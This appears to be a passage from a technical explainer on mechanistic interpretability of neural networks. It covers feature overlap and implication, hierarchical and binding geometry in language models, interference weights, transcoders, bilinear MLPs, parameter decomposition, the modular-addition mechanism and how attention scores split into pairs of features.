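The overlap $w_1 \cdot w_2$ is 0 and the Jaccard index is 1. Conversely, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ have an overlap of 0.8, but their Jaccard index is 0 if the features are never active on the same input.

We can tell the two features in the table apart because the ratio of their values changes between A and C. If their values were always equal, every activation would be a multiple of $(1, 1)$, and we could not tell from the activations alone whether there were two features or one.

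Overlap can cause interference even when only one feature is active. With the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, if feature 2 alone is active, at value 1, the reading along feature 1's direction is 0.8. A threshold can remove false readings like this, as in the Tuesday detector, but it generally cannot correct the errors that arise when both features are active. When a network is short of dimensions, overlap is therefore safer between features that rarely occur together. Lack of room does not seem to fully explain which of these features overlap in trained models. On the weekday circle, Monday overlaps with Tuesday far more than with Thursday, although no two days are active at once. More generally, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that the features learned by sparse autoencoders cluster in space far more than random directions would.

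### Implication and exclusion

Overlap and the Jaccard index are symmetric, so neither can express that "dog" implies "mammal" but not the reverse. Suppose that among 1,000 inputs the "dog" feature is active on 10 and the "mammal" feature on 40, including those 10. The Jaccard index is 0.25 in both directions. The conditional probabilities differ:

$$P(\text{mammal} \mid \text{dog}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{dog} \mid \text{mammal}) = 0.25$$

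Ten inputs without an exception are weak evidence for an implication. If the inputs are independent, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). About 300 inputs without an exception would lower this bound to 1 per cent.

Two latents also need not have the same logical relation as the properties they are named after. For example, the word "short" starts with S, but in the absorbing dictionary described earlier, the latent for "starts with S" is off whenever the latent for "short" is on.

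### The geometry of categories

If one category contains another, their directions might show it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied this at the last layer, where the model compares its activation with one unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$. They first whitened these vectors, which means shifting and stretching the space until the vectors have the same variance in every direction:

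$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

They then looked for a vector $\ell_w$ for each category $w$ such that

$$\ell_w \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} \lVert \ell_w \rVert^2 & \text{if } y \text{ belongs to } w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If this holds for "animal", adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to the whitened activation raises the logits of all animal words equally. The model becomes more likely to name an animal, but the odds of "dog" against "eagle" stay the same. Park and colleagues prove that for such vectors

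$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus an offset perpendicular to it. Reading "animal" from the mammal vector therefore gives the same value as reading it from the animal vector. This is a geometric counterpart of implication: being a mammal implies being an animal.

To test this on Gemma-2B, they used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words. The readings, divided by $\lVert \ell_w \rVert^2$, were close to 1 on the other 30 per cent and close to 0 on random words. The cosine between parent and offset was also close to 0, as predicted.

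On average, adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 and changed the logits of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. The second change varied across individual mammal–reptile pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Because the unembedding is linear, these changes are the same in every context, so the test measures a property of the unembedding vectors, not how the model uses the categories in a sentence.

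*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that whitening in a high-dimensional space produces much of this geometry by default. With the same code, "joy" was orthogonal to "sadness", though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with random objects showed the same patterns, as did an untrained unembedding matrix. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$.

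A small example explains why invented categories can pass the test. Suppose whitening has made the vectors of six tokens, $a$ to $f$, orthogonal and of length one. Call the first three tokens "bleggs" and call token $a$ a "lant". On Park and colleagues' scaling, the vectors are

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(a + b + c), \qquad \ell_{\text{lant}} = a$$

The critique gives $\ell_{\text{blegg}}$ as a plain sum, but the relation to the parent requires the factor of one third. With that factor, $\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot \ell_{\text{lant}} = \tfrac{1}{3} = \lVert \ell_{\text{blegg}} \rVert^2$, so the offset is exactly orthogonal to the parent. The categories are meaningless, and the orthogonality follows because the lants are a subset of the bleggs.

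Park and colleagues report two controls that bear on the objection. In one, they replaced the parent with a random category, and the cosine was far from 0. Lee and colleagues point out that this control is weak. If $c$ and $p$ are unrelated, $c \cdot p$ is about 0, so $(c - p) \cdot p$ is about $-\lVert p \rVert^2$. If the two vectors also have equal length, the cosine is about $-0.71$, regardless of what the model has learned.

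In the other, better control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words to remove any connection between a word's meaning and its vector. When they estimated parent and child from all their words, the offsets stayed orthogonal even with shuffled vectors, as in the blegg example. They then estimated each category from its own random 70 per cent of words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine fell to about $-0.2$ with the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 with the real ones.

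Unrelated word vectors would produce a drop of about this size. If all word vectors are orthogonal and each category vector is the average of its sample, the cosine is $-0.24$ for a child with half its parent's words and $-0.16$ for one with a quarter. The drop doesn't occur with the real vectors because mammal words missing from the "animal" sample still have the animal component. This result and the readings on held-out words are good evidence that many categories have a direction in the unembedding, though orthogonality alone adds little to that evidence.

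These results may not hold in other layers, because the whitening relies on the unembedding. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies intermediate layers and names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the geometry differently. It predicts, from how often words appear near each other, that the main directions of variance separate broad categories first and finer ones later. It finds this pattern both in language models and in word2vec, an older set of word vectors, and concludes that the hierarchy is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal directions.

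### Binding a colour to a shape

None of these relations can tell "red cube, blue ball" from "blue cube, red ball". As with the duck and the capybara, both scenes give the same sum of directions:

$$w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{cube}} + w_{\text{blue}} + w_{\text{ball}}$$

One remedy is to give each object its own matrix. If $x$ is the sum of the first object's features and $y$ the sum of the second's, the network stores

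$$h = Ax + By$$

For a concrete case, list the features in the order red, blue, cube, ball. Let $A$ copy the first object into coordinates 1 to 4 and $B$ copy the second into coordinates 5 to 8. The scenes then differ:

| Scene | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue ball | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | $(0, 1, 0, 1)$ |
| Blue cube, red ball | $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ |

The matrices can also share coordinates. Wattenberg and Viégas note that with random orthogonal matrices, $Av$ and $Bv$ are nearly orthogonal for any feature vector $v$, so both objects can use the whole space, though with more interference. An autoencoder trained on such activations would probably learn two latents for red, one along $Aw_{\text{red}}$ and one along $Bw_{\text{red}}$, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. They suggest looking for a single linear map that pairs up many seemingly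 redundant latents, which would be strong evidence for this kind of binding.

Even with separate matrices, no affine readout can answer "is there a red cube?" for these two scenes if their objects can come in either order. The reason is the same as for "blue egg" earlier: the two orders of one scene add up to the same vector as the two orders of the other, but the answers differ. The network needs a nonlinear step, such as

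$$\text{red}_1\,\text{cube}_1 + \text{red}_2\,\text{cube}_2$$

where the subscripts refer to the first and second object.

Another binding mechanism stores these products in the activation. With colours as rows and shapes as columns, it adds up the outer product $w_{\text{colour}}\, w_{\text{shape}}^\top$ for each object. The two scenes become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

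The top left entry now shows whether there is a red cube, and the order of the objects makes no difference. Multiplying the first matrix by the cube vector $(1, 0)^\top$ gives $(1, 0)^\top$, the vector for red.

The drawback is that the outer product of two vectors with 4,096 entries each has about 16.8 million entries. Proposals for practical use compress the matrix back to the original length, which makes the answers approximate. There are also up to $m^2$ combined directions for $m$ features, and many combinations may be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas mention a catalogue of latents with separate entries for prepositions in scientific texts and prepositions in texts about poetry, but none for prepositions in general. Such latents might be products of two features, though training the autoencoder could also have split one feature.

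A network can also bind by reference, by marking the vectors at the tokens "red" and "cube" with the same identifier. In this scheme, two tokens with vectors $t_1$ and $t_2$ belong together if

$$A_{\text{id}}\, t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}}\, t_2$$

for some fixed matrix $A_{\text{id}}$. The identifier could be different in every text, as long as it matches. A probe or an autoencoder that looks at one activation at a time might therefore find no consistent feature, even though the model uses the identifier.

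The limited evidence from language models favours identifiers over outer products. Wattenberg and Viégas cite 2023 work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found a subspace in which similar vectors mark bound tokens. For outer products and their compressed forms, Wattenberg and Viégas report a largely negative study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and some positive evidence from recurrent networks. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) proposes that language models look up facts by order of mention. If so, the identifier for the red cube would mean roughly "first", which would make it easier to find than an arbitrary marker and similar in concept to the separate matrices $A$ and $B$.

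### Sets of latents change when a phrase gets longer

If features added up, "shovel" would keep its latents in "yellow shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by putting up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns in the frame "This is a …". They counted how many of the noun's original latents were no longer active.

Typically, 20 to 60 per cent did. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and later ones added to it. Losses also tended to grow with depth, and with a single adjective they levelled off at around 50 per cent in later layers. The pattern was broadly similar across Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-2's result is the least informative because its TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents active, so every new latent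 displaces an old one.

Autoencoders don't have to behave this way. Bolik and colleagues also built artificial activations by adding known, nearly orthogonal directions. For these activations, the set for two features together mostly matched the union of their separate sets, with a Jaccard index usually between 0.8 and 1 when the autoencoder was wide enough.

Two explanations suggest themselves, and neither fits the data well:

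- Interference from the adjective's directions could push other latents below their thresholds. Adding random latent directions to Gemma's activations did switch off a comparable share of latents in some layers, but mainly in early and middle ones, whereas the real losses grew with depth.
- Absorption could replace a general latent with a more specific one. But Matryoshka autoencoders, which reduce absorption, showed much the same losses as other types.

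Some of the lost latents may not have changed much. In Gemma 3 270M, up to about 60 per cent of them had been active in an earlier layer, according to the same autoencoder. Of these, around 80 per cent had a value near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative, but in Mistral 7B nearly all were negative. Counting active latents also does not distinguish a small dip below the threshold from the loss of a large value. Because the experiment varied only adjectives, it does not show how many latents would disappear if the added word described nothing.

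The sets of active latents also matched human judgements poorly. The overlap between different words' sets was almost unrelated to how typical a bird people consider a robin or a penguin to be. When words were sorted into human categories, with 1 being a perfect score and 0 being chance, the best scores in the smallest Gemma model were 0.46 for latent sets and 0.47 for the model's input embeddings. In the largest, they were 0.44 for latent sets and 0.40 for input embeddings.

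These losses make it harder to state relations between latents. Suppose two latents are both active on "shovel", and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of staying active when an adjective is added. Both stay active in 36 per cent of cases, and exactly one does in 48 per cent. Each case where only one stays active is an exception to an implication that held perfectly on the bare nouns.

Researchers who claim a relation should therefore state the token position, layer, threshold and range of phrases it covers, and test it on phrases they did not use to find it. Comparing the latents' values before the threshold is applied would also help distinguish a real change in the relation from a small shift that switches one latent off.

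## How does an MLP layer compute new features from old ones?

An MLP layer computes new features by adding up old ones with different weights and applying a nonlinear function to each sum. A single neuron can already combine two features logically. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so the neuron computes "$a$ and $b$". This is the same threshold that picked out blue eggs earlier.

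The neuron does not receive $a$ and $b$ separately. It takes the dot product of the whole activation with its input weights $q$, so a feature with write direction $w$ enters the sum with weight $q \cdot w$. For the formula above, that weight has to be 1 for $a$ and $b$ and 0 for every other feature. With superposition, some of the other weights will not be 0. Suppose a third feature $g$ leaks in with an overlap of 0.1:

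$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + 0.1\,g - 1)$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $g$ | Correct value | Value with the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The threshold removes the leak's effect only when $a$ and $b$ are both absent. Raising it to 1.1 and dividing the result by 0.9 would remove the false 0.1, but the neuron would then output 1.11 when all three features are present. If ten features like $g$ are active along with $a$, the weighted sum is 2, the same as when only $a$ and $b$ are active, so no threshold can distinguish the two cases.

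Computing many such combinations can also require a wider network than storing their results. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Adler and Shavit about certain families of logical tasks on sparse inputs. It shows that a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in such a family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

### Virtual weights and interference

Suppose one part of the network writes feature $u$ along $w_u$, a later part reads feature $v$ along $r_v$, and $W$ is the product of the weight matrices on a path between them. Raising $u$ by one unit changes the reading of $v$ along that path by

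$$r_v^\top W w_u$$

This number is the virtual weight from $u$ to $v$. On the direct path through the residual stream, $W$ is the identity, so the virtual weight is $r_v \cdot w_u$. In the example with the leak, $r_v$ is the neuron's input weights $q$, and the three virtual weights are 1, 1 and 0.1.

The 0.1 is a real connection, but it plays no part in computing "$a$ and $b$". Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They study them in small networks that squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and read it out again:

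$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The virtual weights between the features are the entries of $W^\top W$. For the triangle code from earlier, with three features in two dimensions, they are

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network's task is to pass each feature through unchanged, so ideally this matrix would be the identity. The six entries of $-\tfrac12$ are interference. In this example, one could distinguish them from the real weights by size, since every real weight is 1.

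Size no longer distinguishes real weights from interference weights when the computation itself has weak connections. Olah and colleagues trained another toy network to approximate $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, where the nonzero entries of $A$ lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions. The real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. If a real connection has strength 0.1 and an interference weight is 0.3, any cutoff that removes the interference weight also removes the real connection.

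There are at least two better ways to define interference. One is to compare each virtual weight with the weight a larger network would have if it had a separate dimension for every feature. Another is to remove the weight and see whether the model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, increases. Both require a lot of computation, because ten million features have $10^{14}$ pairs. Olah and colleagues tested substitutes that require less computation, such as a weight's average effect on its target, and describe all their results as preliminary.

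It is not clear that interference weights can be ignored, because they affect the output. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail. Leaving these weights out may give a clearer account of the algorithm that training favoured, but that account may be less accurate for unusual inputs.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned MLP features and logits. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" (as in ACETYLCHOLINE) straight to the logits favours "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. This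 result does not depend on having found the right features, because tokens and logits have known meanings.

Large weights are not always interference. One feature that responded to Chinese text had its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights improved the predictions. Large weights can also cancel each other out. A feature that responded to line breaks had its largest direct inputs from the token's position, but position also affected it through attention in almost exactly the opposite way, so the two effects added up to little more than a constant.

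Turner and colleagues therefore ranked the weights by how much they changed the output probabilities. The loss was about 3.3 nats at the end of training. Removing the bottom 70 per cent of the weights raised it by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. Ranking the weights by size worked much less well. Still, almost half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so a filter that kept every helpful weight would leave tens of millions to interpret. Giving up some of the benefit would leave far fewer, because an estimated 2.4 per cent of the weights supply 90 per cent of the total. Turner and colleagues suspect that further progress depends on finding better features rather than better filters.

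### From one side of an MLP to the other

A virtual weight describes only a linear part of the network, so it can't capture the "and" neuron, which depends on its threshold. Researchers have tried four main ways of relating an MLP's input features to its output features. Below, $F$ is the function the MLP computes and $h$ is its input.

| Approach | Form of the relation | Result for "$a$ and $b$" |
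|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | $r_v^\top\, \dfrac{\partial F}{\partial h}\, w_u$ | 0 when $a = b = 0$, and 1 when $a = b = 1$ |
| Transcoder | $z_v = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_v \cdot h + b_v)$ | One latent that equals $c$ |
| Interaction matrix | $h^\top Q_v\, h$ | The product $ab$ |
| Weight decomposition | $W = \sum_i p_i\, q_i^\top$ | One component that reads $a + b$ |

### Jacobians

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the MLP's outputs with respect to its inputs. In full, the relation in the table is

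$$r_v^\top\, W_2\, \mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_1 h + b_1)\big)\, W_1\, w_u$$

For ReLU neurons, $\sigma'$ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The resulting virtual weight includes only paths through neurons that are on, so it can differ for every input.

This makes it a poor description of an "and". When $a$ and $b$ are both 0, the derivative with respect to $a$ is 0, as if $a$ had no effect on $c$. When both are 1, the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are both 1, as they would be if the neuron computed $a + b$.

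Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the derivative along a straight path from zero to the actual input:

$$a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial c}{\partial a}(ta,\ tb)\, dt$$

For $a = b = 1$, the neuron is on only in the second half of the path, so $a$ and $b$ contribute $\tfrac12$ each, which now adds up to the neuron's output of 1. But the average $\tfrac12(a + b)$ would give the same contributions, so they still do not show that $c$ requires both features.

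*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim et al., 2024) uses Jacobians to choose the features themselves, so that as few of them as possible interact. The method works backwards from the output. At each layer, it drops directions along which the activations hardly vary and rescales the others to equal variance. It then stacks the Jacobians for all inputs into one matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer, and the method drops those with almost no effect. Integrated gradients, combined over the dataset, measure the connections between the remaining features.

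In small image classifiers, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The method found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. When Bushnaq and colleagues set this feature to its average value for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent, which is good evidence that the network used the feature to tell the two groups apart.

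Results for other models were weaker. In only three of the five networks trained on modular addition did the MLP need fewer connections than with ordinary principal components. In GPT-2 Small, the connections across MLP layers stayed dense, and the features were no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form does not work for large language models. It assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so it cannot separate features in superposition.

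### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that researchers train to imitate an MLP. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has latents with read and write directions, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad F(h) \approx \sum_i z_i w_i + b'$$

Training again includes a sparsity penalty, so few latents are active at once.

Each latent is now a single neuron, such as the "and" neuron, and the nonlinear step is explicit. Between a latent $u$ in one layer and a latent $v$ in a later one, only a linear path remains. Along the residual stream, $u$ contributes

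$$z_u\, (r_v \cdot w_u)$$

to the sum inside $v$'s ReLU. The value $z_u$ depends on the input text, while the virtual weight $r_v \cdot w_u$ is the same for every text. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, use the same split in image generators. They make it exact for one input by holding the attention weights and the normalisation factors fixed and by adding back the transcoder's error as a separate term. Attribution graphs chain contributions of this kind from input to output.

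*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders trained on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness to the model and human interpretability. They also revealed new details about how GPT-2 Small handles "greater than" comparisons.

A transcoder can imitate an MLP's outputs well without computing them in the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by very different steps. The "and" neuron is a simpler example. If $a$ and $b$ always occur together in the training data, a latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ predicts $c$ perfectly there, but it is wrong when $a$ occurs alone.

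Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers, have a further way to go wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model with known logic that they can replace a chain of several steps by a sum of single steps. For example, suppose a network computes $x = $ "$a$ and $b$" in one layer and $y = $ "$x$ and $g$" in the next. A latent in the first layer could compute

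$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + g - 2)$$

and write the result directly to the second layer's output. It equals $y$ for all eight inputs, but $x$ has disappeared from the explanation. Deleting $x$ between the two layers would tell the two mechanisms apart. In the original network $y$ would become 0, while the transcoder's $y$ would not change.

### Interaction matrices

One can avoid the approximation by building models whose MLPs are easier to analyse. A bilinear MLP has no threshold and multiplies two linear readouts in each neuron:

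$$g(h) = (Wh) \odot (Vh)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. After the output weights, the value along any output direction $u$ has the form $h^\top Q h$. The interaction matrix $Q$ follows from the weights alone:

$$Q = \sum_k u_k\, \tfrac12\big(W_k V_k^\top + V_k W_k^\top\big)$$

Here $W_k$ and $V_k$ are the two read directions of neuron $k$, and $u_k$ is that neuron's write weight along $u$. Input features $i$ and $j$, with values $f_i$ and $f_j$, together contribute $2 f_i f_j\, (w_i^\top Q\, w_j)$. The number $w_i^\top Q\, w_j$ relates the two old features to the new one and is the same for every input.

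In this kind of MLP, "$a$ and $b$" is the product $ab$. Its interaction matrix has $\tfrac12$ in the two off-diagonal places and 0 on the diagonal, and its eigenvectors give

$$ab = \tfrac14 (a + b)^2 - \tfrac14 (a - b)^2$$

If only $a$ is present, the two terms cancel. If both are present, only the first remains.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its strongest interactions are between features for negation and features that favour negative words, and neither kind has much effect by itself. The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Unless a negation feature is also present, a sentiment feature activates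 both eigenvectors about equally, so their opposite contributions roughly cancel. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example because it was clear.

For most of the many features studied in three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to predict the feature's value with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where it was active. In a test with a known answer, a network classified images of digits by their similarity to one hidden target image. The weights had one large eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector showed the target.

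The method's main drawback is that it needs a bilinear model. Pearce and colleagues report that such models perform almost as well as current designs, but widely used models have other kinds of MLP. A fixed $Q$ is not exact even for the gated MLPs in Llama models, because of the gate function. In deep models, the method also still relies on a sparse autoencoder for the output directions, so it inherits the autoencoder's errors. Eigenvectors are always perpendicular, so they may be unable to match features that overlap.

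### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weight matrices instead of imitating its layers. Each matrix becomes a sum

$$W = \sum_i p_i\, q_i^\top + \Delta$$

in which component $i$ reads along $q_i$ and writes along $p_i$, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. Any matrix has countless decompositions of this form. The aim is to find one in which each input needs only a few components.

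*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into components. A second network estimates how important each component is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing any combination of the components with importance 0, wholly or partly, should not change the output. This is stricter than requiring this only when all of them are removed at once. For example, if one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

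Nobody can test every combination of removals, so training uses some chosen at random and others chosen by an adversarial search, which adjusts the removals step by step to damage the output as much as possible.

The decomposition of the model's 24 matrices, not counting the embedding and unembedding, allowed up to 38,912 components. It used 9,972 of them, with an average of 205 needed for each token. With all components present, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the components of nonzero importance, the loss was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training.

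Stronger adversaries still break it. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model's output. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is 0 if they are the same.

| Steps of the adversary's search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The adversary is allowed to weaken each component only as far as the decomposition marks it as unimportant. Some of the components it weakens evidently do matter in combination. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, which is reasonable to a degree, because a search over nearly 10,000 components can make many tiny effects add up when they would normally cancel. But no one has yet established how much robustness a correct decomposition should have.

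The decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both methods used the same training objective. It also avoided splitting, as the number of components in use stayed about the same when Braun and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many, while larger transcoders used more and more latents.

The method does not fully explain how features relate across an MLP. In the "and" example, it finds a component that reads $a + b$, but the "and" comes from the threshold, which is not part of any weight matrix. Similarly, components of the MLP's input matrix write to the neurons and components of its output matrix read from them, with a nonlinear function in between. Braun and colleagues use gradients to relate components across this function, but they note that the gradients are valid only near a particular input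 and that a more general description is still to be found.

### How a network multiplies two waves

Small transformers trained on modular addition show how much such a gap can hide. The task is to add $x$ and $y$ and give the remainder after division by 113. The network represents each number as an angle, or rather as several angles at different frequencies. For one frequency $k$, let

$$\alpha = \frac{2\pi k x}{113}, \qquad \beta = \frac{2\pi k y}{113}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{2\pi k n}{113}$$

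where $n$ is a possible answer. The logit for $n$ contains a multiple of $\cos(\alpha + \beta - \gamma)$, which is largest when $n$ is correct. The inputs to the MLP are sines and cosines of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately, so, as with the weekday angles, the network somehow has to obtain the products $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$ and $\sin\alpha\sin\beta$ from them.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described the MLP as carrying out these multiplications. They checked this by running the network on all $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs, and the description fitted well. But ReLU neurons cannot multiply exactly. The researchers had the right features before and after the MLP, but did not know how its neurons approximated the multiplications so closely.

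One later guess was that the neurons approximate squares by straight pieces and subtract them, using the same identity as the bilinear "and". *Modular Addition Without Black-boxes* found a different mechanism, in which the neurons together approximate an integral. A simplified version has one neuron for each of many phases $\varphi$. Every neuron receives

$$\cos(\alpha + \varphi) + \cos(\beta + \varphi) = 2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha - \beta}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha + \beta}{2} + \varphi\right)$$

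The left side is a weighted sum of the available sines and cosines, so the input weights can compute it. Each neuron applies a ReLU and adds the result to the logit for $n$ with weight $\cos(\gamma + 2\varphi)$. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral with a simple value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta + \varphi)\big)\cos(\gamma + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac23 \cos(2\theta - \gamma)$$

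With $\theta = (\alpha + \beta)/2$, the right side is $\tfrac23\cos(\alpha + \beta - \gamma)$, the wave the network needs, and no single neuron has to multiply anything to produce it. A few neurons are enough for a good approximation, since seven evenly spaced phases give the integral to within about 5 per cent of its largest value.

This account also predicts that the signal almost vanishes when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are half a turn apart, because the result keeps the magnitude of the factor $2\cos((\alpha - \beta)/2)$. Pure multiplication would not have this effect. Other frequencies can compensate, because the angles for the same two numbers are generally not half a turn apart at those frequencies. Knowing the mechanism also helps researchers prove bounds on the network's errors from its weights, without running every input.

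Nobody can run a language model on every possible text, so the exhaustive check that supported the first account is impossible for language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition in GPT-J has the same gap in the step from the helices for the two numbers to the helix for their sum.

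## How does attention relate features at different token positions?

Only attention heads relate features at different token positions, and each head has two parts that we can study separately. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what it copies from them.

The copying is the simpler part. Suppose feature $n$ has value $b_n$ and write direction $w_n$ at an earlier position $j$, and a later component reads feature $v$ along $r_v$ at the current position $i$. Through this head, feature $n$ adds

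$$A_{ij}\; b_n\, \big(r_v^\top W_O W_V w_n\big)$$

to the reading of $v$. The part in brackets is a virtual weight and is the same for every text. "Copying" is a loose term, because $W_O W_V$ can turn one feature into another. Some heads even push a repeated token's logit down, as the explainer *Induction Heads* points out.

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ changes from text to text and depends on features at both positions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) therefore describes a head by rules about pairs of features. In each rule, feature $a$ at an earlier position and feature $b$ at the current position together make some output feature more or less likely.

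### Attention scores as sums over feature pairs

Before the softmax, the attention score is a product of two activations, so it splits into pairs of features. If $h_i = \sum_m a_m w_m$ at the current position and $h_j = \sum_n b_n w_n$ at the earlier one, then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt d} = \sum_{m,n} \frac{a_m b_n\; w_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K w_n}{\sqrt d}$$

where $d$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors. In practice there are also terms for biases and for the part of each activation that the features fail to reconstruct.

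A text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. The table shows the score that a toy head with $d = 4$ computes between the second "Aunt" and "Sally", with feature values in brackets.

| Feature at "Aunt" | Feature at "Sally" | $w_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K w_n$ | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (4) | "follows Aunt" (3) | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| "Aunt" (4) | English text (2) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
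| English text (2) | "follows Aunt" (3) | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| English text (2) | English text (2) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The total is 6.5, and nearly all of it comes from one pair. An ordinary English word elsewhere in the text scores only 0.8 because it lacks the "follows Aunt" feature.

Real activations have many more pairs. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* uses a mask to keep a few of them, on the expectation that most pairs add only noise that hardly matters after the softmax. The noise is harmless only if its total is small. If each of the 10,000 pairs randomly adds or subtracts 0.01 from the attention score, the total is typically about 1 in size, enough to change one position's weight relative to another's by a factor of 2.7.

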